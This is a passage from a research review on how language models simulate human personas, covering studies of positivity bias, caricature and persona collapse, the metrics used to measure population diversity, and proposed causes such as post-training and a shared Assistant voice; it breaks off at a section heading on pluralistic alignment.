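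The same tendency appears when models answer questions without being given a biography. Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025), in *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, told seven models to be one of eight kinds of person from Bangladesh: a man, a woman, a supporter of either main political party, a Muslim, a Hindu, a Christian or a Buddhist. A sociologist wrote 100 questions on politics, gender and religion, and people who identified with each label answered the same questions as the models.

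The models' answers averaged 5.99 on a happiness scale from 1 to 9, while the human answers averaged 5.60. The calculation left out fairly neutral words, so the difference across the full text is probably smaller. The models used "harmony", "freedom" and "support" more than people did, and "violence", "corruption" and "failure" less. On questions about coups, communal violence and disputed elections, these more positive answers can leave out much of what people wanted to say.

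Three annotators also judged whether each answer was good. About 87% of human answers passed, compared with 61.7% for GPT-5, the best model, and 37.3% for Jamba 1.5 Large, the worst. I put less weight on these figures. In one published example, a human supporter of each party explains who declared independence in 1971. Both answers passed even though they contradict each other, so the annotators were evidently not grading historical accuracy. GPT-5's answer as a supporter of one party failed even though it closely matches that party's human answer, and it's hard to see what standard would separate the two.

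People also rated the models' personas as less credible than those written by humans, with GPT-5's averaging 5.48 out of 7 and the humans' 6.21. They gave the models' personas lower scores for empathy too, meaning how well they felt they understood the persona.

A model can therefore add positivity both when it writes the biography and when it speaks as that person. Li and Yao saw the result in conversations that GPT-4.1 wrote between three of the Columbia personas. The characters mentioned the right jobs and hobbies, but introverts and extraverts talked alike and almost everyone was optimistic. A set like this would be a poor test of how an assistant treats users who are bitter, bored or in despair, even if it matched the population on employment and marital status.

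Better source material seems to reduce the problem. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) attributes the "overly positive" personalities mostly to training that makes models follow approved values. Prompts designed to counteract this training helped somewhat, but profiles of literary characters created by human authors produced the closest match to human personality scores. This supports using richer and more realistic descriptions, but it doesn't make fictional characters a good sample of a population. Novelists choose people to whom interesting things happen, so a set of their characters would probably include too few people with ordinary lives.

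## Do models given different personas behave like different people?

Accurate profiles are of little use if the model gives much the same answer for every persona or turns each one into a caricature. Researchers first studied caricature, one group at a time. More recently, they have compared whole populations of personas with populations of people and found persona collapse, where the responses of many different personas cluster instead of spreading out as human responses do.

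### Caricatures and flat groups in early models

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) count a simulated response as a caricature if it is both recognizable and exaggerated. They had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as 15 personas, such as a Black person or a conservative, with 100 responses for each combination of persona and topic. They then trained a classifier to distinguish these responses from those of an unspecified "person" on the same topic. The classifier beat chance for every persona, and its average accuracy in the interviews was above 95%.

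Being recognizable isn't a fault in itself, since conservatives really do have different opinions on many topics. The exaggeration score is more informative. It places responses on an axis that runs from typical comments on the topic to typical text by the persona. If c is the average position on this axis,

exaggeration = [c(persona and topic) − c(topic alone)] / [c(persona alone) − c(topic alone)].

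The score runs from 0, when the persona's comments on cars read like anyone else's, to 1, when they show no sign that the topic was cars.

In the forum setting, the scores were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. On the topic of computers and electronics, for example, GPT-4's nonbinary persona wrote about identity issues, while its persona with no specified demographic wrote about electronics. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health led to more caricature than specific ones, so asking narrower questions is a simple precaution.

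The test has no human participants, so it compares GPT-4's personas with GPT-4's default person, not with real nonbinary people or conservatives. It also misses some stereotypes. GPT-4's female personas scored low, even though one of their comments praised a new vacuum cleaner.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, recruited 3,200 people for a study of 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Members of each group answered questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest, then answered as members of the group, giving 100 responses per group and question.

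If a model portrays a group well, its answers should be closer to the members' than to the outsiders'. Wang and colleagues compared the two distances using six measures on each of the four models, giving 24 comparisons per question. When asked what it is like to be a member of the group in America, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. The six measures all use the same responses, so the 24 comparisons are not independent.

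On political questions, the problem remained for nonbinary people (32 of 48 comparisons) and people with impaired vision (27 of 48), but mostly disappeared for white people (15 of 48). For example, when asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", which is how a sighted person might well imagine blind people think about immigration. The problem disappeared on tasks such as judging whether a message was toxic, where identity made little difference to the answers.

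Wang and colleagues also found within-group flattening in all four models. In 100 responses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on an opinion scale. This comparison is a bit unfair, because people placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. But nearly all the other measures of variety, which used the text directly, also showed that the models' answers were less varied than people's. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied.

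### How to measure persona collapse

*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats each persona's answers to a 44-question personality questionnaire as the coordinates of a point. Real respondents' answers form a second set of points in the same space, and three measures compare the two sets.

Coverage is the share of real people who have a persona nearby:

Coverage = (1/N) × Σ 1[distance from person j to the nearest persona ≤ r(j)], summed over N real people.

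The bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The radius r(j) is the distance from person j to the k-th nearest other human, so people with more common answers have smaller circles.

The Hopkins statistic measures clumping. It uses an equal number of random locations and randomly chosen personas:

H = Σu / (Σu + Σw).

Here u is the distance from a random location to the nearest persona, and w is the distance from a persona to its nearest neighbour. If personas are scattered at random, u and w are about equal and H is 0.5. If they form tight clumps with empty space between them, u is much larger than w and H approaches 1.

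Neither measure shows how many independent ways the personas differ. In one of Xiao and colleagues' illustrations, points along a single winding line reach a coverage of 0.89. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is meant to catch this. Let r₁ to r_k be the distances from a point to its k nearest neighbours:

LID = −1 / [(1/(k − 1)) × Σ log(r_ℓ / r_k)], summed over ℓ from 1 to k − 1.

LID measures how quickly a point gains neighbours as the search radius grows. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a flat surface, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in d dimensions.

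### Eight models and 1,144 personas

Xiao and colleagues sampled 2,000 combinations of 26 attributes, including age, country, social class, politics, hobbies, medical history and a level (low, neutral or high) for each Big Five trait. They removed 856 that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant. Eight models then answered the questionnaire as each of the remaining 1,144 personas. The human answers came from 2,058 Americans in the public dataset Twin-2K-500.

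| | Coverage | Hopkins | LID | Fidelity (ρ) | Trait gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
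| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

The bottom four models have extra training for role-play. In seven of the eight models, the personas are more clumped than people and vary in about 5 to 7 dimensions, compared with 14.4 for people. Widening the search radius by 10% roughly quadruples the number of neighbours at a dimensionality of 14.4, but adds only about 60% at 5.1.

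Human coverage is 1.00 by construction, because everyone has other people within their own radius. A fresh sample of 1,144 Americans would score lower, about 0.89 if k were 5. Qwen3-4B's coverage of 0.80 may therefore be fairly close to what real people would score, although its dimensionality is only half theirs.

The dimensionality of about five may come from the profiles, which stated each persona's level on the Big Five, the same five traits the questionnaire measures. A model that worked out all 44 answers from these levels would ignore the other 21 attributes and produce at most 3⁵ = 243 kinds of persona, forming clumps in a five-dimensional space. Human answers also contain some randomness, which raises their dimensionality, so the difference in stable personality is probably smaller than the figures of 14.4 for humans and 5 for personas suggest.

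High dimensionality can come from noise, which seems to account for most of the variety in MiniMax-M2-Her's output. The model has the highest dimensionality in the study and no clumping, but it covers only 6% of the real people and hardly follows the profiles. When it introduced the same persona three times, about 83% of the variation in its writing style came from differences between repeats rather than between personas.

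Adding personas increases variety only slightly. Xiao and colleagues drew samples of 50 to 1,100 personas, and coverage and dimensionality rose slowly with sample size, staying far below the levels measured in humans. This gives reason to doubt that a billion personas would behave like a billion different people, though the experiment stopped well short of that size.

Collapse also depends on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B answered "3" to 83.7% of the personality questions, but it used the rating scale more fully than any other model when judging 131 moral dilemmas. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on the personality questions, yet in 17 of the dilemmas it gave the same rating for every persona.

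Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's moral ratings. So collapse doesn't always mean that models sort people into stereotyped camps, as they seemed to do when answering questions about gender roles. But it isn't clear that such a small effect is a fault. The personas judged who was in the wrong in somebody's account of a dispute, and politics may not matter much to that judgment. No people judged the same disputes for comparison. The personas were also told to judge as an "impartial, third-person observer", which is close to an instruction to leave their politics aside.

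In the self-introductions, 89% mentioned the persona's gender, 86% the country, 57% politics, 30% age and 23% social class. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a society simulated this way would look mixed by gender and nationality but have almost no socioeconomic life. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because they searched for a fixed list of keywords. Social class may really be missing, but the figure for age is probably far too low. One published introduction includes "I'm 62 years old", but the search counts "years old" as a mention of age only for children. According to the paper's analysis, Llama-3.1-8B opens its introductions with name, age, gender and location, yet the search found age in only 20% of them. The gender figure may be too high, since a plain text search for "he" followed by a space also finds "the".

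### Why faithful personas are exaggerated

Persona fidelity in the table is the rank correlation (ρ) between the trait level in the profile and the persona's score on that trait. The trait gap is Cohen's d:

d = (mean of high personas − mean of low personas) / standard deviation within the groups.

Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a gap above 6, and Qwen3-32B, which followed the profiles most closely, had the largest gap, 13.7. Xiao and colleagues note that differences between human groups on these traits usually have a d of 0.1 to 0.5, and that a d of 2 already counts as "huge".

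A rank correlation depends only on order. It falls when some "low" personas score above some "neutral" ones, and the easiest way to prevent such overlaps is to move the groups to opposite ends of the scale. Once the groups no longer overlap, moving them further apart or making the members of each group more alike doesn't lower the score. A d of 13.7 requires the members of each group to be very alike, because averages on a five-point scale can differ by at most 4 points, which limits the standard deviation within the groups to about 0.3. Fidelity scores thus reward both faults in the opening section's invented example, exaggerating the differences between groups and flattening the differences within them.

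The comparison with human groups is too harsh, though, because a d of 0.5 might describe the difference between men and women, who are not chosen for being high or low on a trait. If real people's scores follow a bell curve and a researcher sorts them into equal thirds, the top and bottom thirds differ by a d of about 4.1. By that standard, Qwen3-4B's gap of 4.2 is unremarkable, but Qwen3-32B's is still more than three times too large.

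Sorting people this way also gives a rank correlation of about 0.94, the same as Qwen3-32B's. A model can therefore have both high fidelity and a realistic spread, but researchers who select a model on fidelity alone cannot tell a realistic population from a polarized one. Low fidelity does not prevent polarization, as MiniMax-M2-Her shows.

### Do richer personas differ more?

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that adding facts to profiles made the personas more alike inside the models, although more facts should make them easier to tell apart. They had personas answer a fixed set of questions about things like advertising and lifestyle, averaged the model's internal activations over the answers, and measured the average distance between personas.

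| Attributes in the persona | Average distance in Qwen-72B |
|---|---|
| Age and gender | 14.38 |
| + education | 7.55 |
| + decision style | 6.33 |
| + background | 5.90 |

A large Llama model showed a similar fall, from 14.19 to 6.43. Base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, started with smaller distances, which fell by 23–35%. Profiles from well-known collections were also close together in Qwen-72B, with average distances of 5.25 for Nemotron-Personas and 6.84 for PersonaHub. Longer text alone doesn't seem to cause the fall, because expanding the same attributes from 12 tokens (words or word fragments) to about 2,000 didn't steadily reduce the distance.

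The team also looked at groups of people who disagree with each other, because distances between activations do not measure differences in behaviour. The pairs of groups that disagreed most in real life were not reliably the pairs that disagreed most in the simulation. Correlations between real and simulated disagreement ranged from −0.37 for GPT-4o's ratings of websites to 0.30 for one small model's survey answers. They may be weak partly because the study used only pairs with strong disagreement, and leaving out the mild cases makes any correlation harder to detect.

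Simple personas also better predicted whether the public would engage with a company's social media posts. Averaged over three industries, personas with only an age and a gender were right 61.8% of the time. Detailed customer profiles written by GPT-5.2 were right 52.7% of the time, expert-defined ones 50.7%, and a model without personas about 50%. On marketing emails, the simple personas scored 70% and GPT-5.2's profiles 58.6%.

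These results don't show that the extra detail made the personas perform worse. The sets also differed in whom they represented, since the customer profiles describe a brand's ideal customers, a narrower group than men and women of all ages. Accuracy also varied when Bhattacharyya and colleagues changed only the length and format of the same personas. On the social media task, it ranged from 53.8% to 63.7%, a spread about as wide as the gap they attribute to richness.

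True details about a real person do help, but not by much. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, point out that a model can predict someone's answers quite accurately by giving the average answer to each question. They therefore split every answer into two parts:

answer = average human answer to the question + this person's deviation from it.

They then measured how much of the variance in people's deviations the models' predictions explained. GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.10% with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographic traits, and 4.44% with the person's full record from earlier surveys. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models explained between 2.19% and 3.44%. Across four datasets, each with its own model, the figures ranged from 1.8% to 10.8%.

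People aren't perfectly predictable, so a model's score should be compared with a ceiling below 100%. When participants in Twin-2K-500 answered the same questions about four weeks apart, 61.2% of the variance in their deviations was stable. A model with full information could have explained that much, but the one tested on this dataset explained 5.3%. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the persona-based predictions.

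When Ahn and colleagues swapped GPT-4.1's predictions between participants, the 4.44% fell to almost nothing, so the model was using something from each person's persona. That may have been largely demographic information. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that models given rich individual data matched people's answers only slightly better than models given demographic traits, and concludes that models rely heavily on demographics even when given much more information.

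### Newer models and real people's profiles

Xiao and colleagues' study has three limitations: the 1,144 personas are sampled combinations that don't represent any population, the human reference data come from Americans, and none of the eight models is a frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Xiao and colleagues argue that the American reference makes their estimate conservative, because the whole world would be even harder to cover. But some of the personas live in countries such as Nigeria and China, and a model that portrayed them accurately could get a lower coverage score because their answers differ from Americans'. One plot avoids this problem because it shows Qwen3-32B's answers when given the profiles of the 2,058 Americans themselves, and those answers still form separate clusters.

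Suchecki and Florès, whose personas each copy a real European's profile, fill most of these gaps. Their two models are proprietary, though neither was the strongest of its family. To count dimensions they used the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

The λs are the amounts of variance along independent directions. With 15 questions, PR is 15 if the variance is spread equally across all directions and 1 if it all lies along one. PR was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. PR differs from LID, but the models' values are again much lower than the human one, this time with real profiles from 28 countries.

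Both models answered like the typical person with a given profile. Their answers had a correlation of 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini) with the estimated average answer for people with that profile, compared with 0.44 for those people's own answers. The correlation with the answers of the actual person described was only 0.28 and 0.26. Running the models repeatedly doesn't reproduce the differences between individuals, because the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation among people that their profiles don't explain.

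*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compared real and simulated respondents to two US surveys by their complete sets of answers. For each real respondent, it measured the distance to the nearest simulated one. Under its main settings, all six models did worse than a program that drew each answer separately, in proportion to how often real respondents gave it. That program ignores how answers go together, so it can easily produce contradictory respondents, such as a devout atheist. It presumably does better because it keeps the full spread of answers to each question.

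When each persona makes a single choice, nearly all of them can choose the same option. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) reports that with a Qwen model, the choices of separately prompted personas collapsed onto one dominant answer in 85% of scenarios. Collapse was most severe where one option looked like the rational one, but it also occurred in matters of taste, with about 96% of choices on food preference going to the same option. A smaller test with GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern.

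Traits that should be independent also change together. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed only a persona's attitude to risk and found that in all 13 models tested, unrelated choices changed too, such as whether the persona preferred a bright orange or a grey phone case. They then told five open models that the persona had no colour preference, or the equivalent for another trait, but the unrelated choice still shifted noticeably in 38–76% of test cases. Stating a definite preference nearly eliminated the shifts, but a researcher can't list a preference for everything a persona might be asked about. If changing one trait also changes others, a population will vary in fewer ways than its profiles suggest.

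The most recent models are much better at describing different minds than at imitating them. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 473 British and American adults on personality questionnaires and trick questions. One trick question was how much dirt is in a hole 3 feet deep, wide and long. The answer is none, but many people say 27 cubic feet. Each persona's profile stated how likely the person was to stop and reflect on an intuitive answer.

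On the questionnaires, the personas followed their profiles closely. On the trick questions, every persona played by Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks, including those described as the least reflective. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro made mistakes, but on a newly assembled four-question test, 49–82% of their personas got everything right, compared with 8% of people. Most of their other personas got none or one right. The scores so varied more than people's did, but few personas had middling scores, as most people did.

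Sonnet 5 came closest to the human pattern of errors. On an established test, its personas gave the tempting wrong answer almost exactly as often as people did. On the newly assembled test, they gave it about 16 percentage points less often than people did. No human answers to the new test were public before the models' training data ended, so published results may have helped Sonnet 5 match people on the older test, though the questions also differ.

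The gap between description and behaviour also appears outside puzzles. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that assigned traits showed up reliably in models' self-descriptions but not in their behaviour on tasks. Weatherhead and colleagues also asked what respondents would do when medical advice conflicted with claims on social media, and when professional and public reviews of a restaurant disagreed. They coded the written answers for 15 behaviours, such as which sources a person would consult. In every run, 8 to 11 of these behaviours were at least 20 percentage points more common among personas than among people. A developer who used these personas to test how an assistant handles users who believe bad medical advice could easily conclude that such users are rare.

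## Why do simulated people become alike?

Suppose 60% of real people with a given profile support turning a car park into a community garden and 40% oppose it. A model simulating 1,000 people with that profile could easily produce 1,000 supporters. Researchers have several explanations for the missing 400 opponents, and more than one is probably right, but most of the evidence comes from poems, metaphors and simple probability tests rather than from personas.

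Some explanations depend on how developers train models. A base model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. This usually starts with fine-tuning on example answers and continues with preference training, where the model learns to produce answers that raters prefer.

### Descriptions by outsiders

People rarely mention their own demographic traits when they write about something else. If a blind man complains online about a late train without saying that he is blind, a model can't learn from his complaint what blind people think about trains. The word "blind" mostly appears in text about blindness, and sighted people probably write much of that. A prompt that says "you are a blind person" then leads the model to draw on these descriptions, which would explain why GPT-4 brought up eyesight in its answer about immigration.

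The best test so far is a comparison by Wang and colleagues. For some groups, they found that models' answers were closer to outsiders' guesses than to members' own answers. This fits the explanation, but the study didn't examine training text, and a model could also learn stereotypes from what members write about their own group. A more direct test would be to train two small models on the same forum posts, one with each writer's traits attached and one without, and check whether the first portrays the groups better.

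Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that homogenization starts with gaps in the training text and that models then amplify whatever is most common in it. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse. If the opening didn't give the nurse's gender, the model defaulted to a woman in a relationship with a man. Even when the story began with a nurse "and his partner", Claude sometimes made the nurse a woman.

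In van der Linden and colleagues' audit, two of the models gave every worker in the typical occupation the same gender. Most nurses are women, so a woman is the best single guess, but a model that copied its training text would still sometimes write a male nurse. Training text can therefore explain which gender a model produces more often, but something else must make it give that gender to every worker.

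### Raters prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that preference training does this because of typicality bias, a tendency of raters to favour conventional text even when it is no better. They model the reward that an answer y to a prompt x receives in training as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x),

plus a noise term. Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives to the answer, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. The strength of the bias is α. Preference training looks for a model π that maximizes

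E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL term measures how far the new model has moved from the base model, and β sets the penalty for moving. The solution has a known form, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). Substituting the biased reward gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If two answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for both, so only the power γ changes the split between them. Suppose the base model reproduces the 60/40 split on the garden, α is 0.4 and β is 0.1. Then γ is 5, and the two answers have weights of 0.6⁵ = 0.078 and 0.4⁵ = 0.010, so the split becomes 88/12. With a γ of 10 it would be 98/2. For this to happen, raters only have to prefer the answer that sounds more familiar, whether or not they like gardens.

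To check that the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, where both answers had the same score for correctness. Raters found the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. But α may include some real quality, because a clearly written answer may be both more predictable and more useful than an equally correct one. The estimates also use log-probabilities per token, while the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer, so putting 0.57 into the formula wouldn't predict how much variety a model loses.

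A bigger problem for this explanation is that about 70% of the loss of variety in one model's poems came before the model had learned from any preference ratings. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive versions of the model as one minus the average similarity between poems. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after fine-tuning on examples and 10.8% after preference training.

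Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, repeated this kind of comparison on 15 tasks with Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish every training stage. The numbers show how much of the base model's variety in meaning each stage removed or restored, in percentage points:

| Version of Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
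|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think probably lost so much variety in the first stage of training because its example answers came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from more sources. Preference training still removed a large share of Instruct's variety. On prompts about contested values, which are the closest to an opinion survey, all of Think's training stages together removed 78% of the variety.

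Losing variety isn't always bad, because some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers. On one coding test, Karouzos and colleagues found that only 38% of the loss remained when they counted correct answers alone. This doesn't apply to the garden example, where neither answer is wrong. Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily make a model's answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can also end up too varied, depending on the model and the data.

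*Verbalized Sampling* is named after its prompting method, which asks a model for five poems with a probability for each instead of a single poem. The most typical single poem is a cliché, but the most typical list with probabilities should resemble the range of poems the base model learned. This prompt raised the variety score after preference training from 10.8% to about 30%, so post-training seems to hide much of a model's variety without deleting it.

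The stated probabilities may not be the reason Verbalized Sampling helps. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o gave 100 answers with each prompt to simple questions. It covered 93% of the possible answers when the prompt just asked for all of them, and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

### A shared default voice

Models might also sound alike because they all default to the same helpful, articulate character. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and collected 50 answers per request from each model. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your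 Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

These numbers make the models seem more repetitive than they are, because the only baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do repeat themselves to some extent.

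Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the study's best-known example, that metaphors about time fall into two clusters, rivers and weavers. In the study's data, 90% of the answers mention a river and about 3% mention weaving, which is, if anything, more uniform than two clusters would be. But "time is a river" is also an ancient human cliché, and neither team has human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

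When they told models to be a poet known for startling imagery, the participation ratio more than tripled. This is the count of independent directions described in the previous section. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. So a persona may change an answer's wording far more than the idea behind it.

Jiang and colleagues do not determine the cause. Developers may use similar data, or train their models on text that other models wrote. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character in models' internal activations. The team had three open models play 275 roles and averaged each model's activations for each role. The main difference between roles was how much they resembled the default Assistant. Consultants and reviewers were at one end of this scale, with the Assistant itself almost at the extreme,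 and ghosts and bards were at the other.

Models often kept their Assistant identity when playing roles close to the Assistant. For example, when Qwen played an economist and was asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

A persona from a census sample, such as a retired accountant, is probably much closer to a consultant than to a ghost, so it may be especially prone to this. The Assistant end is also associated with being calm and methodical, and the other end with being flippant and bitter, which fits the optimistic personas described earlier. But Lu and colleagues didn't measure how much personas vary. Someone could test the link by pushing a model's activations away from the Assistant while it plays personas from a census sample, then checking whether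 its answers vary as people's do. They might not, because pushing too far often produced mystical, theatrical prose, which is also a uniform style.

Post-training can't be the only source of the Assistant character. In the one base model where the team mapped the main directions, they were nearly identical to those found after post-training. Pushing base models toward the Assistant end also made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants, so the Assistant seems to build on helpful people in the training text.

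### How 60/40 becomes 100/0

Even a model with perfect knowledge of the 60/40 split will return 1,000 supporters if each persona gives the single most likely answer. The effect on differences between groups is less obvious. Suppose a second group of the same size splits 40/60. Coding support as 1 and opposition as 0 gives these variances:

| | Support in each group | Within groups | Between groups | Total | Share explained by group |
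|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% and 40% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 4% |
| Most likely answer | 100% and 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% |

Choosing the most likely answer removes the variation within each group and exaggerates the difference between them, while total variance stays the same. If the second group had instead split 55/45 in favor of the garden, both groups would support it unanimously, leaving no variation. Whether the rule exaggerates group differences or erases them therefore depends on how the groups split on each question.

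Developers can make a model draw answers at random instead of always taking the most probable one, but this helps only if the model's probabilities are realistic. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It chose the 70% option in all 200 attempts, even with random drawing switched on. They then asked five personas 20 survey questions, 50 times each. The answer never changed in 57% of persona-question pairs.

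Raising the temperature couldn't fix this. In some of the probability tests, the model's top answer was more than a million times as likely as the next one. Recovering a 70/30 split from such odds would take a temperature of about 17, but the maximum setting is 2. Turning off step-by-step reasoning doesn't seem to help either. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 recovered almost no variety when reasoning was off, and Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's personas covered the same share of real people with reasoning on or off.

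Giving the same answer 50 times is a fault when the persona is just six demographic traits, as it was here, and stands for everyone who shares them. It would be reasonable in a persona that stood for one individual, since a real person asked about a garden 50 times would mostly do the same. GPT-4o also seems to contain more accurate information about the spread of answers than its personas show. When Jang and colleagues asked it directly how the public would answer each of 100 survey questions, the total variation distance between its estimates and the real results was 22 percentage points, compared with 46 for the personas.

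### What a profile leaves out

People differ much more within demographic groups than between them, as Xiao and colleagues note, so a profile with only demographic traits leaves out most of what determines someone's opinion. If a predictor had only the profile and reported the exact average answer for people who fit it, its answers would vary between profiles but not within them. In Suchecki and Florès's European data, those answers would have only 19% of the variance of people's real answers, and 44% of the standard deviation.

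A model that lacks information about individuals can still produce a varied population. If 60% of real people support a policy, the model could answer "support" for a random 60% of personas and "oppose" for the rest, which would match the overall split. But these random answers would match a real person's answer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while answering "support" for everyone would be right 60% of the time. Researchers who select models by how often they predict individuals correctly will therefore favour the model that gives every persona the majority view.

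Missing information also can't explain exaggerated group differences. A predictor that only lacked information would vary between profiles exactly as much as people do, but in the European data the variance between profiles was more than twice the human figure for both Gemini and GPT-5-mini. Adding information may not fix the problem either, because in Ahn and colleagues' tests even people's full survey records improved the predictions only slightly.

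### Before and after post-training

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on how post-training affects simulated opinions. It combines 20 datasets of human choices and judgments and tests how well models predict the distribution of a group's answers. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction no better than giving every option the same probability scores 0.

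The team compared the base versions of 13 models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained to follow requests. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but the gain shrank as disagreement grew. It reached zero at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, which is roughly a 76/24 split on a yes-or-no question. On more evenly divided questions, such as the garden question at 60/40, tuning made predictions worse. The correlation between disagreement and gain was −0.94, but this was calculated from averages over groups of questions and would be weaker for single questions.

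Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning adds 6.46 points directly, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, and subtracts 1.74 points by making their predictions less spread out. On this estimate, tuning still improves predictions about groups overall.

The comparison has a weakness, because the team read the base models' answer probabilities directly but had the tuned models state percentages. A base model that cannot predict people's opinions may also spread its probabilities evenly, which scores well when people are divided. This could explain some of the base models' advantage on divided questions.

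Jang and colleagues gave base and tuned versions of models the same task of drawing from a stated distribution. The tuned versions did worse in all three model families. Mistral's average error rose from 20 to 45 percentage points even though, according to public descriptions, it had no preference training. In OLMo-2, the error grew at every stage, from 24 points in the base model to 32 after fine-tuning on examples, 41 after preference training and 44 after reinforcement learning. These results suggest that post-training as a whole is a cause of collapse and that preference training is responsible for only part of it, although the tests used abstract options rather than people.

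The main gap in the evidence is that few persona studies cleanly compare the same model before and after preference training. Xiao and colleagues tested only post-trained models. They left out base models because these don't reliably follow instructions to play a persona, so a difference in variety could just reflect bad role-play. Further training on role-play didn't undo the collapse in variety, but that result doesn't show what caused the collapse.

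Researchers may be able to simulate people with base models without relying on instructions, since Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 play survey respondents by continuing first-person backstories. A researcher could give the same backstories to every published stage of Olmo 3 and compare the spread of answers with that of the real respondents. The researcher could then swap the backstories between respondents, as Ahn and colleagues did with their predictions, to test whether the base model's extra variety is related to the people it is supposed to represent.

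## What do these faults mean for claims of pluralistic alignment?

Pluralistic alignment means making AI systems serve people whose values and preferences differ, instead of one average user. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to be pluralistic. Testing each one depends on different features of a persona set, so a set can be good enough for testing one and misleading for another.

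### Three forms of pluralism

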